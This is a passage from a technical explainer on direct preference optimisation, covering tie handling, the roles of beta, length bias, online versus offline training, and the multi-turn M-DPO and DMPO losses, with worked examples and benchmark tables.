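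Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found a use for pairs whose two replies have similar ratings. They split UltraFeedback by the gap between the ratings and saw DPO's results worsen as the gap narrowed. So they applied DPO to the pairs with a wide gap first, then fine-tuned on only the preferred replies from the pairs with a narrow gap. This did better than DPO on all the pairs.

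Other papers change the objective. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps the total probability of the two replies from falling, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for a replacement for the KL divergence. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical problem.

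### Preferences that look certain

A separate problem arises when every judge prefers the same reply, or when only one judge has been asked. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give the ratio that an ideal DPO policy would reach if a share p of judges prefer y_w:

π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x) = π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

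With β = 0.1, a preference rate of 73% multiplies the reference model's ratio by about 20,000, and a rate of 99% multiplies it by about 9 × 10^19. At 100%, no finite ratio is large enough for any value of β, so the pull towards the reference model no longer limits the ratio. A pair with only one label shows 100% agreement in the data. Training stops long before the ratio becomes infinite, but in the GPT-2 run the average gap between the two log-probabilities grew from 54 after 100 passes to 129 after 1,000, on the same 100 labels.

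Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

L = (Δ − 1/(2β))²

Here Δ is the preferred reply's log-ratio minus the rejected reply's. With β = 0.1 the target is 5, which the worked pair already meets, since 2 − (−3) = 5. IPO would keep this difference at 5 and would reduce it if it grew to 8, whereas DPO would keep increasing it. IPO doesn't prevent displacement, because log-ratios of −1 and −6 also differ by 5. Razin and colleagues observed displacement under IPO too.

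A milder fix keeps the logistic loss but assumes each label has a small probability of being wrong. If that probability is 10%, the loss for a single label is lowest at a margin of 2.2 and rises at larger margins.

Single labels are most misleading when two replies are almost equally good, because the label makes an almost arbitrary choice look certain. Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence and ran DPO on the best and worst of them. When they added pairs of almost equal quality, translation quality fell at nearly every distance from the reference model. They then changed the preference model to allow for ties and labelled the close pairs as ties. With this change, they could add those pairs without losing quality.

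### The two jobs of β

A smaller β lets the ideal policy move further from the reference model but also weakens each update. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, separates these two effects. He assumes that training effectively stops on a pair once the gradient with respect to Δ, which is β × σ(−βΔ) in size, falls below some threshold τ. The difference in log-ratios at that point is

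Δ = (1/β) × log(β/τ − 1)

If β is less than 2τ, the gradient is below the threshold from the start and the policy barely moves. The difference is largest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks as β increases further.

His experiments with Qwen3-4B-Instruct followed this pattern. The KL divergence from the reference model was 0.54 per token at β = 0.01, rose to 0.83 at β = 0.002, and almost vanished at even smaller β. These β values are far below the usual 0.1, and he used plain gradient descent. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each step, hide much of the effect until β is very small.

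The DPO loss depends only on the product β × Δ, so two runs with different values of β can have nearly identical loss curves even when one policy has moved several times further from the reference model. Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss with the same optimum, so that trainers can set β and the learning rate separately.

### A bias towards length

An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so length affects it. Raising every token's probability by 1% gives a 200-token reply a log-ratio of about 2 and a 400-token reply a log-ratio of about 4. If the preferred replies in a dataset tend to be longer, the policy can widen many margins by making the typical wording of long replies slightly more likely, whether or not the judges preferred those replies for their length.

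In *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …*, Cho relays reports from his students that DPO favours long replies even when the preferred and rejected ones don't differ in length. This evidence is anecdotal, and the effect looks milder in a measured case. Pang, Zhu and colleagues report that DPO raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 10.2% to 16.8% without a correction for length and from 3.7% to 9.4% with one, so most of the gain remained after the correction.

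Reply length also contributes to displacement. Razin and colleagues noticed that in pairs with high CHES scores, the rejected reply is often longer than the preferred one. The hidden embeddings of different replies nearly always have a positive inner product, so extra tokens in the rejected reply raise the score.

The usual fix is to divide a reply's score by its length. SimPO, a method from 2024, scores a reply by its average log-probability per token and drops the reference model. If we keep the reference model and divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens, the 200-token and 400-token replies both score 0.01. Conversations need a different correction, because their length also depends on the number of turns.

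### Pairs written by other models

Each pair contains only two of the many replies a model could write, so DPO relies on generalisation for the rest. This is riskier when the replies come from other models, because the policy's own most likely replies, including its typical mistakes, may never appear in training.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes the result in a narrow task where a model adjusts sound settings and must follow a strict output format. DPO on a fixed dataset broke the format when β was low. GRPO, which trains on the policy's own fresh replies, kept 100% of outputs valid even without a penalty for moving away from the reference model. But GRPO also had an explicit penalty for malformed output, so the two methods differed in more than the source of the replies.

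On-policy pairs don't guarantee safety either. In the refusal experiment, training on pairs of the model's own replies did the damage. Razin and colleagues also trained on replies that other models wrote and people labelled, and those caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals. For that problem, a clear contrast between the two replies in a pair mattered more than their source.

One remedy is to repeat DPO in rounds, sampling new replies from the latest policy each time. When Pang, Yuan and colleagues did this on GSM8K, accuracy was 73.1% after the first round and 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the next three. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8%, so fresh replies helped more than extra data. But more rounds can also lower performance. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds with a 3-billion-parameter model and deliberately flipped 10% of the labels.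 Performance peaked in the second round and then dropped. They blame the common practice of using each round's policy as the next reference model, which carries errors forward.

### The implicit reward as a judge

New replies need their own preference labels, which a DPO policy can in principle supply through its implicit reward. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by training implicit and explicit reward models from the same six language models, with the same data and loss. The explicit models computed their scores from the hidden embedding of the whole reply.

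The implicit reward models were usually worse than explicit ones at picking the better of two new replies from the same dataset, whether or not the researchers had paraphrased or translated the replies. On maths and code, which the training data did not focus on, they did as well or better. The researchers' explanation is that an implicit reward is tied to particular tokens, so raising it for one reply may leave the reward for a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. An explicit reward model works from hidden embeddings, which tend to be similar for replies with similar meanings.

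Another possible explanation was that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must also learn to write good replies. Razin and colleagues tested this using routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start, which are hard to find but easy to check. On new graphs, the implicit reward model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one, even though it never produced a correct route.

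High accuracy on preference pairs is weak evidence that a DPO model writes good replies. With β = 0.1, the policy can score every correct reply higher than every incorrect one by a margin of 1 without raising the probability of a correct reply by more than a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. If that probability began at one in 10^20, the policy would still almost never write a correct reply.

### DPO against online reinforcement learning

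The 2024 comparisons mostly favoured PPO over DPO, but they often changed two things at once, the loss and whether the model trained on fresh replies. *Humanline* (2025) cites evidence that the replies matter more than the loss: PPO on a fixed dataset performs about as well as ordinary DPO, and DPO on fresh replies closes much, but not all, of the gap to PPO.

The most direct test comes from Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025). In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, they started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often they updated the model that generated the replies. Offline DPO used only replies from the starting model, online DPO generated replies with the latest weights at every update, and semi-online DPO updated the generating model's weights at intervals. An automatic checker marked maths replies correct or incorrect, and a separate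 reward model picked the best and worst replies to open-ended requests.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 |

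The first three columns show the percentage of maths problems solved, and the last shows the length-corrected win rate with GPT-4 as judge. The maths results are too close to tell whether online DPO or GRPO is better. Online DPO leads on AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, it scored higher with one judge model and GRPO scored higher with another. Offline DPO trails everywhere, by about 5 points on Math500 and 30 on AlpacaEval.

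Fresh replies therefore explain most of online training's advantage in these tests, but they don't have to come from the latest version of the model. Refreshing the generator only every 100 updates gave 58.9% on Math500, as good as any other method. This makes training more efficient, because trainers can generate a large batch of replies in parallel between refreshes. Semi-online DPO still needs generation and scoring during training, which the original method avoided.

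The choice of loss may still matter for harder tasks. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) discusses an earlier comparison in which PPO substantially outperformed DPO on competition programming, even when DPO was run in repeated rounds. The paper attributes this to PPO making better use of information about individual tokens when intermediate steps are critical. Lanchantin and colleagues did not test programming and used a single 8-billion-parameter model, so their near-tie may not hold on such tasks.

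### DPO in published recipes

Developers who use DPO choose their pairs carefully. Chen and colleagues quote Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3, whose developers kept only pairs in which one reply was clearly better. For Qwen2 (2024), Alibaba's team sampled several replies from the current policy and had a reward model choose the best and worst. *AIPO* lists Llama 3 among the earlier users of the likelihood term.

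Attention has since shifted to reinforcement learning because of reasoning models, and Lanchantin and colleagues note that GRPO is now widely used to train them. Some open recipes still use DPO alongside reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained Olmo 3, released in November 2025, with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

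## Applying the loss to a whole conversation

In the kettle conversation, the model wrote three replies, and the rest of the text came from the customer and the shop's database. The single-reply loss assumes that the model wrote everything after the prompt, so extending it to a conversation means separating the model's replies from the text it received.

### A conversation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes tasks of this kind as a Markov decision process. The history s_t is the state and the model's reply a_t is the action. The reply and the answer o_t then join the history to form the next state:

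s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, o_t)

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Conversations satisfy this because the state contains everything that came before.

Preferences now compare whole trajectories. Each trajectory has a hidden score u(τ), its utility, in place of the reward r(x, y), and the Bradley-Terry model gives the chance of preferring τ_w to τ_l as σ(u(τ_w) − u(τ_l)). In a maths task the utility could simply be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The objective becomes

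E[u(τ) − β Σ_t KL(π(· | s_t) ‖ π_ref(· | s_t))]

so the penalty for moving away from the reference model applies at every turn.

If we treat everything after the first prompt as one long reply and use ordinary DPO, its formula for the best policy adjusts the probability of the user's words as well as the model's. Suppose half of all customers answer a question politely and half angrily, and that polite conversations have a utility of 1 and angry ones 0. With β = 1, the formula would raise the share of polite customers to 73%, which the model can't do because it doesn't write their messages.

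### When every step has a known result

Even a single reply is a decision process if we treat each token as a step. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text plus the token, so the state and action fully determine the next state. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses this to show that DPO still works when every step has its own reward r(s_t, a_t).

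Their argument uses the value of a state, V(s_t), which is the highest score the objective can still reach from that point. It counts both the expected rewards to come and the penalties for moving away from the reference model. For a whole reply treated as one action, the value of the prompt is the familiar β log Z(x). Under the best policy, every step satisfies

β log(π*(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)) = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

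The implicit reward of a step is therefore the reward it earns plus the change in value it brings about. When we add up all the steps, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel, which mathematicians call telescoping, and the value after the last step is zero. Only the value of the start remains:

Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) = β Σ_t log(π*(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)) + V(s_1)

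Two trajectories that start from the same state share V(s_1), so it cancels when we subtract one total reward from the other, just as β log Z(x) did for two replies to one prompt.

The same algebra works for whole turns if every tool returns a fixed answer. Suppose the kettle customer has given her order number. The model can open her order record or the shop's general refund page, and the reference model opens each half the time. The model then grants or refuses the refund. The reference model grants it 80% of the time after reading the record and 20% of the time after reading the general page. Granting the refund has utility 1, refusing it has utility 0, and β = 1. The value is 0.620 at the start, 0.865 after the record and 0.295 after the general page.

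| Trajectory | Utility | Log-ratio of the lookup | Log-ratio of the decision | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the record, grants the refund | 1 | 0.245 | 0.135 | 0.380 |
| Opens the general page, refuses | 0 | −0.325 | −0.295 | −0.620 |

For the lookup, the log-ratio is the value after the lookup minus the value at the start. For the decision, it is the utility minus the value after the lookup. When we add the two log-ratios, the value after the lookup, which differs between the trajectories, cancels. Each trajectory's sum is therefore its utility minus the starting value. Both trajectories have the same starting value, so their sums differ by exactly 1, the gap in utility. We can calculate this difference from the policies alone.

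The separate log-ratios also show how much each step contributed. Opening the general page lowered the total by 0.325, and refusing lowered it by another 0.295. A policy that fitted the preferences perfectly would contain this step-by-step breakdown even though each label covers a whole trajectory.

To see whether trained models learn such a breakdown, Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B to summarise Reddit posts. They put errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The model's implicit rewards changed mainly at the altered words. This is encouraging, but they show only a few such examples and call for larger tests.

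The result requires both trajectories to start in the same state and run to an end, and each action to lead to one known next state. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) also assumes a shared starting state and known next states in its extension of DPO, which it calls "not straightforward". It writes the loss in terms of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action, and warns that the frequencies that minimise this loss may not match any possible policy.

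Rafailov and colleagues named multi-turn conversations as a promising direction for later work. Their derivation covers text the model writes itself, where adding a token has only one possible result. In a conversation, the same question can lead to different results because a customer can answer it in many ways.

### What the user's answers add

In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) worked backwards from the last turn to derive the best policy for conversations that include outside answers.

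Nothing follows the last reply, so the last turn is ordinary DPO with s_T as the prompt and u as the reward, and the value V(s_T) is β log Z(s_T). An earlier reply earns nothing directly. Its worth, written Q, is the value of the next state, averaged over the answers that the user or tool might give:

Q(s_t, a_t) = E[V(s_{t+1})]

The best policy at that turn has the usual form, with Q in place of the reward:

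π*(a_t | s_t) = π_ref(a_t | s_t) × exp(Q(s_t, a_t) / β) / Z(s_t)

Again V(s_t) = β log Z(s_t), and repeating the step back to the first turn gives the best policy for the whole conversation. Rearranging the formula for each turn and adding up the turns splits the utility of a trajectory into three terms:

u(τ) = A + B + C

A = β Σ_t log(π*(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)), over all T turns

B = V(s_1)

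C = Σ_t (V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})]), over the first T − 1 turns

A is the total implicit reward of the model's replies, which we can compute from the two models. B is the value of the opening prompt, and it cancels when both trajectories start from the same prompt. C is the sum of the surprises in the answers, where each surprise is the value of the state after an answer minus the value expected before seeing that answer.

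In original DPO, C is zero because the only reply ends the episode. It is also zero if the history fully determines each answer, since the actual value then equals the expected one. Xiong and colleagues rely on this for maths problems, where the model writes Python code and an interpreter returns the output. The same code normally gives the same output, although a program that draws random numbers or reads a live web page would break the assumption.

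A human user breaks it routinely. Xiong and colleagues show that, with a probability of at least 90%, C is no larger than

4 × √(Σ_t σ_t²)

where σ_t² is the variance of V(s_{t+1}) over the possible answers to the model's reply. What matters is therefore how much the answers change the prospects of the conversation, not how much they vary in wording. A customer who may type her order number with or without a hyphen adds almost nothing to C.

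### When the user causes the difference

Suppose the model gives the same first reply to two identical complaints. One customer turns out to be cooperative, and the conversation then has a value of 1. The other is hostile, and the value is 0. Both kinds of customer are equally likely, so the expected value was 0.5. C is therefore +0.5 for the first conversation and −0.5 for the second.

Suppose also that nothing the model writes afterwards makes any difference. The utilities differ by 1, so a judge would prefer the first conversation 73% of the time, even though no reply caused that preference. The best policy here is the reference model.

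If the loss omits C, only A can account for this preference. The first replies are identical and follow the same history, so their log-ratios cancel, leaving only the later replies. Training makes the later reply to the cooperative customer more likely and the one to the hostile customer less likely, towards a margin of 1. With β = 0.1, that margin requires their log-ratios to differ by 10. If they were +5 and −5, the policy would be less than 1% as likely as the reference model to write that reply to the hostile customer, even though no other reply would have worked better.

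Averaging over many pairs removes some of this error. C averages zero for any given reply, because it measures each answer against its expected value. If one opening question is better than another, good and bad luck will affect both equally often, and the better question will win more comparisons in the long run. But its advantage will look slightly too small. With a true gap of 1 and luck of ±0.5 in each conversation, the better question wins 71% of the time instead of 73%, and a 71% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.90.

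Averaging helps less with later replies, because each one is also affected by chance events earlier in the conversation. *RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar problem in reinforcement learning. At any turn, it splits the difference between a trajectory's score and the average into the effect of chance events after the reply, the advantage of the reply itself, and the effect of the state the model was replying to. The effect of later chance events averages to zero, but the effect of the state remains unless the attempts being compared share the same history at that turn. In the example, any reply to a hostile customer starts 0.5 below average.

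Even with a lot of data, the DPO loss makes it unlikely that the pressure on different replies to hostile customers will balance out. Rafailov and colleagues point out that, for replies sampled from the reference model, the average implicit reward is −β × KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). This is zero before training, and any change to the policy lowers it. Training can therefore reduce the implicit reward of the losing conversations just by changing how the policy answers hostile customers, whether or not the new answers are better. In the example with β = 0.1, this lowers the average loss even with unlimited pairs.

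Xiong and colleagues suggest training a separate value network to estimate C, so that the loss can correct for it. They leave this to future work and acknowledge that it would make DPO less distinct from reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues instead start several continuations from the same history, which removes the effect of the state. This requires returning the environment to that point, which may be possible in a simulator or code sandbox but not in a shop's conversations with real customers.

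### The M-DPO loss

If C is zero, we can replace π* with the policy under training, as in single-reply DPO. The result is multi-turn DPO, or M-DPO:

L = −log σ(β Σ_t log(π_θ(a_t^w | s_t^w) / π_ref(a_t^w | s_t^w)) − β Σ_t log(π_θ(a_t^l | s_t^l) / π_ref(a_t^l | s_t^l)))

Each sum covers the model's replies in one trajectory, and the two trajectories can have different numbers of turns. Every reply in a pair receives the same weight, β × σ(−margin), so the loss alone doesn't identify the turn where the conversation went wrong.

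The two sums appear in the wrong order in the paper and in Xiong's slides, *Building Math Agents with Multi-turn Iterative Preference Learning*. As printed, the loss would train the model towards the rejected trajectory. The version above uses the order from Rafailov and colleagues' derivation, which also matches the gradient formula later in Xiong and colleagues' paper.

A quicker way to reach the same loss is to replace the probability of a reply in the original DPO loss with the probability of a trajectory. The factors for the user's and tool's answers are the same under both models, so they cancel from each ratio and leave only the factors for the model's replies. But this shortcut doesn't show that C is missing. The longer derivation shows that the loss leads to the right policy when the history determines the answers, and that it is biased when the answers are random.

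In code, the change from DPO is a mask like the one in supervised fine-tuning. Xiong and colleagues apply it by assigning a label of −100 to every token that the model didn't write. Here is how the mask applies to a short maths problem:

| Part | Text | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| s_1, the question | Find the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 13. | No |
| a_1, the model's code | `print(pow(7, 100, 13))` | Yes |
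| o_1, the interpreter's output | `9` | No |
| a_2, the model's answer | The remainder is 9. | Yes |

The output stays in the model's input, so the probability of the final answer still depends on it. The mask only prevents training the policy to make the output itself more or less likely.

Without the mask, the output of a faulty program could dominate a comparison. Xiong and colleagues give an example where bad code produced a long, strange error message. If that message were in the preferred trajectory, training would teach the model to predict it. If it were in the rejected one, the model could widen the margin by getting worse at predicting error messages, without learning to write better code.

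Later work uses the same mask. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) applies multi-turn DPO to agents that interact with an environment over several rounds, and leaves the environment's text out of the loss. It chooses DPO for computational reasons, since data collection and training can run on separate machines. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), which trains agents on command-line tasks, uses DMPO, a variant that also weights turns differently.

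### Tests on maths problems

In a 2025 ICLR paper, Xiong and colleagues tested M-DPO on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set covering subjects such as algebra, geometry and number theory. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each one on 510,000 worked solutions that used Python and were written by another model, Mixtral.

The team then ran three rounds of M-DPO, each on a different third of 60,000 training questions, many of them reworded or adapted from the original training sets. For each question, they sampled 30 attempts of up to six turns, 20 from the latest model and 10 from the previous round's. A program checked the final answers, and the team paired a random correct attempt with a random incorrect one. This gave 15,000 to 20,000 pairs per round.

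They also removed some attempts that reached the right answer after the interpreter had reported an error in the code. In these cases, the model had ignored the error and may have memorised the answer. At the start of each round, the previous round's policy became the new reference model.

The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, first on GSM8K and then on MATH.

| Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Further fine-tuning on correct attempts | Single-turn DPO | M-DPO |
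|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-it-7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 79.2 / 47.3 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-it-7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 78.8 / 48.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 43.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma-2-it-9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 84.2 / 52.6 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

These are 2024 results on small models, so the differences between methods matter more than the scores. M-DPO improved on supervised fine-tuning by 2.2 to 6.4 percentage points. It also beat further fine-tuning on only the correct attempts every time, which suggests that the incorrect attempts contained useful information. A version of KTO for unpaired trajectories, derived alongside M-DPO, did about as well on three of the four models.

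Comparing M-DPO with single-turn DPO tests the effect of the mask, because single-turn DPO treated the interpreter's output as part of the model's reply. Both methods ran over several rounds. M-DPO scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Chance could explain part of any one gap, since a score of about 80% on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems has a standard error of about 1 point. But M-DPO's lead was consistent across models and tests, so a real but modest effect is likely.

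Updating the reference model mattered more. With the updates, Gemma-1.1-it-7B went from 77.5% on GSM8K to 81.5%, 82.5% and 83.9% over the three rounds, and from 46.1% on MATH to 49.1%, 49.7% and 51.2%. With the original fine-tuned model as the reference throughout, it finished at 79.9% and 48.0%, below the main run's scores after one round, when the reference was still the original model.

A fixed reference model limits how far the policy can move over the whole run. Updating the reference model each round limits only the movement within that round, so the policy can keep moving towards a higher reward. Xiong and colleagues suspect that this works well in maths because checking a final answer gives a more accurate signal than the reward in a general chat task. Fu and Xue blamed updating the reference model for carrying errors forward, but they had deliberately corrupted some of their labels.

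The strength of the penalty, β, still mattered. For Gemma-1.1-it-7B, 0.1 gave better final results than 0.01 or 0.5. Setting β to 0.01 produced the largest gain in the first round, but the model's attempts then became less varied, and later rounds brought less improvement. Sampling all the attempts from the latest model, instead of including some from the previous round's model, lowered the final score on MATH from 51.2% to 49.5%. Reduced variety could also explain this drop, because attempts from the latest model become more alike as it improves. The share of correct attempts rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last.

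The likelihood term that had helped Pang, Yuan and colleagues made M-DPO worse, lowering the final scores to 81.7% and 49.5%. It did keep the preferred trajectories more likely, with an average log-probability of −126 at one point in the third round, compared with −166 without it. When the team started with a model fine-tuned for only 100 steps, one round reached 61.0% on GSM8K with the term and 57.8% without it. The term may therefore help mainly when the model hasn't yet learned the format of the task.

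In his slides, Xiong questions whether the Bradley-Terry model suits tasks outside chat. If a correct attempt has a utility of 1 and an incorrect one has a utility of 0, the model gives the correct attempt a 73% chance of winning, but an automatic check always picks it. Training on these labels therefore keeps increasing the margin between the two. The best checkpoint usually came after 150 to 600 updates in a round. Xiong also reports that results peaked at about 30,000 to 50,000 samples, and he recommends improving data quality instead of adding more data.

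The team also measured how often at least one of n attempts at a problem was correct. M-DPO raised this rate for small n, but beyond 16 attempts the models before and after preference training did about equally well. The training made correct solutions more likely on the first try, but mostly for problems that the fine-tuned model could already solve given enough attempts.

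## Weighting early turns and correcting for length: the DMPO loss

M-DPO gives every reply in a trajectory the same weight and adds up their log-ratios, so a longer trajectory contributes more terms to the margin. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) proposed DMPO, a loss that gives early turns more weight and corrects for differences in length. They designed it for language agents, which are models that carry out tasks by acting in an environment such as a website.

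Under the usual objective, each history has its own partition function Z. Shi and colleagues argue that these terms can't cancel in a multi-turn task, and they change the objective so that there is only one Z.

### One partition function for every history

The usual objective penalises the policy for choosing different replies from the reference model at each history it reaches. DMPO instead penalises it for visiting a different mix of histories and replies. The occupancy measure d^π(s, a) describes this mix. It is the share of turns on which the policy meets history s and gives reply a, with later turns counting for less. For trajectories of T turns,

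d^π(s, a) = (1 / W_T) × Σ_t γ^(t−1) × P(s_t = s, a_t = a | π)

W_T = 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.5, each turn counts half as much as the one before. Dividing by W_T, the total discount weight, makes the shares add up to one.

The new objective is

E[r(s, a)] − β · KL(d^π ‖ d^ref)

where the average runs over the pairs that the policy visits, and d^ref is the reference model's occupancy measure. This looks like the objective for a single reply, with a history-reply pair in place of the reply. If d^π could be any probability distribution, the solution would look the same too:

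d*(s, a) = d^ref(s, a) × exp(r(s, a) / β) / Z

Z now sums over every pair of history and reply, so it is one constant. Rearranging gives

r(s, a) = β log(d*(s, a) / d^ref(s, a)) + β log Z

### Trajectories of different lengths

A trajectory's discounted reward is the sum of γ^(t−1) × r(s_t, a_t) over its turns. Each turn's reward includes a β log Z term, and after discounting these terms add up to W_T × β log Z. This total cancels if both trajectories have the same number of turns. If one has five turns and the other ten, with γ = 0.9, the totals are 4.10 and 6.51 times β log Z, so 2.42 times β log Z remains in the comparison.

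Shi and colleagues therefore divide each trajectory's discounted reward by W_T. Each normalized reward then contains β log Z exactly once, so the term cancels between two trajectories of any length.

This division also makes the Bradley-Terry model assume that judges compare average rewards per turn, weighted by the discount, instead of totals. Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, object that the only justification for this is the need to remove Z. Their objection matters most when the reward comes only at the end. With γ = 0.9, a success worth 1 scores 0.160 after the division if it took five turns and 0.059 if it took ten, although the environment rewards both equally.

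Ma and colleagues also claim that DMPO discounts twice, because γ appears in both the occupancy measure and the sum of rewards. This is less convincing, because the discount inside the occupancy measure is the same for both models and so cancels in their ratio.

### How much each turn counts

A history contains everything that came before it, so the pair (s_t, a_t) can occur only at turn t, after all the earlier replies. Its probability is the product of the trajectory's factors up to and including π(a_t | s_t). When we divide the policy's occupancy by the reference model's, only the factors for the model's replies remain, as in M-DPO. Writing ℓ_t for the log-ratio of the reply at turn t, we get

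log(d^π(s_t, a_t) / d^ref(s_t, a_t)) = ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_t

The first reply's log-ratio therefore appears at every turn, and the last reply's appears only once. For three turns, the normalised sum is

(ℓ_1 + γ(ℓ_1 + ℓ_2) + γ²(ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + ℓ_3)) / (1 + γ + γ²)

Collecting the terms gives ℓ_1 a weight of 1, ℓ_2 a weight of (γ + γ²) / (1 + γ + γ²), and ℓ_3 a weight of γ² / (1 + γ + γ²). For any length, the weight of turn t is

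φ(t, T) = γ^(t−1) × (1 − γ^(T−t+1)) / (1 − γ^T)

Shi and colleagues number the turns from 0, so in their paper it reads γ^t (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T). The DMPO loss is

L = −log σ(β Σ_t φ(t, T_w) ℓ_t^w − β Σ_t φ(t, T_l) ℓ_t^l)

where T_w and T_l are the lengths of the preferred and rejected trajectories. These are the weights for a trajectory of three turns:

| Loss | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
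| DMPO, γ = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DMPO, γ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| DMPO, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| DMPO, γ close to 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| M-DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With γ = 0, only the first turn counts, and DMPO becomes ordinary DPO on the opening reply. No value of γ weights all turns equally, as M-DPO does.

Equation 15 in the paper's derivation, which writes the occupancy measure as a product, mistakenly stops one reply too early and leaves out π(a_t | s_t). Taken literally with γ = 0.5, it would give weights of 0.43, 0.14 and 0, so the last reply would not count and a conversation with only one reply would have no loss to train on. The paper's final loss has the correct weights.

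These weights depend on a turn's position, regardless of whether anything went wrong there. In the failed kettle conversation, the model sensibly opened by asking for the order number and made its mistake at the second turn. If it had worded that question differently in the successful conversation, DMPO with γ = 0.5 would push the probabilities of the two openings apart more than twice as hard as those of the replies that decided the outcome.

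In longer tasks, the late turns get very little weight. The last of 14 replies has a weight of 0.033 with γ = 0.9 and 0.00006 with γ = 0.5. This could be a serious problem for tasks that agents usually fail near the end.

The correction also does not give long and short trajectories the same total weight. With γ = 0.9, the weights add up to 2.79 over five turns and 4.65 over ten, though the total never exceeds 10. *When and What to Teach* (2026), which trains web agents, uses a plain average over turns instead, so each turn has weight 1/T and the total is always 1. Both methods count turns and ignore the number of tokens in each reply, so a bias towards wordy replies can remain.

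### When the usual objective already works

The claim that Z can't cancel seems to contradict the M-DPO derivation, in which the values of successive histories cancel. The usual objective gives each history its own Z. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives a separate Z even for each partial reply.

Shi and colleagues reach their conclusion by applying the single-reply formula at every turn, with only that turn's reward in the exponent. This leaves an unrelated log Z(s_t) at each turn. But the best policy also depends on the value of the next history, which is why the terms cancel for M-DPO when the history and reply determine the environment's answer.

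The two claims therefore differ on whether answers are fixed or random. Shi and colleagues themselves define the task so that each history and reply lead to a single next history, which is the case where the usual objective works.

Discounting doesn't prevent the cancellation either. If we multiply both the reward and the penalty at turn t by γ^(t−1), the values still cancel. With γ = 0.5, the log-ratios get weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, close to DMPO's 1, 0.43 and 0.14. So we could favour early turns without an occupancy measure or an extra correction for trajectories of different lengths.

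DMPO's main competitor, ETO, already relies on fixed answers. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ETO, which repeatedly pairs an agent's failures with expert trajectories and trains on the pairs with DPO. ETO treats a whole trajectory as one reply, so Z depends only on the task, and it masks the environment's text. Its loss is the same as M-DPO's.

Song and colleagues tested ETO in simulators, which should respond more predictably than a customer would, but they describe the tasks as partially observable. In a household task, for example, the agent may have no information about which drawer holds a key, so the result of opening a drawer can still depend on luck.

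### An optimum that may not exist

DMPO's derivation has its own gap. An occupancy measure can't be just any distribution, because an agent can only continue a conversation it has begun.

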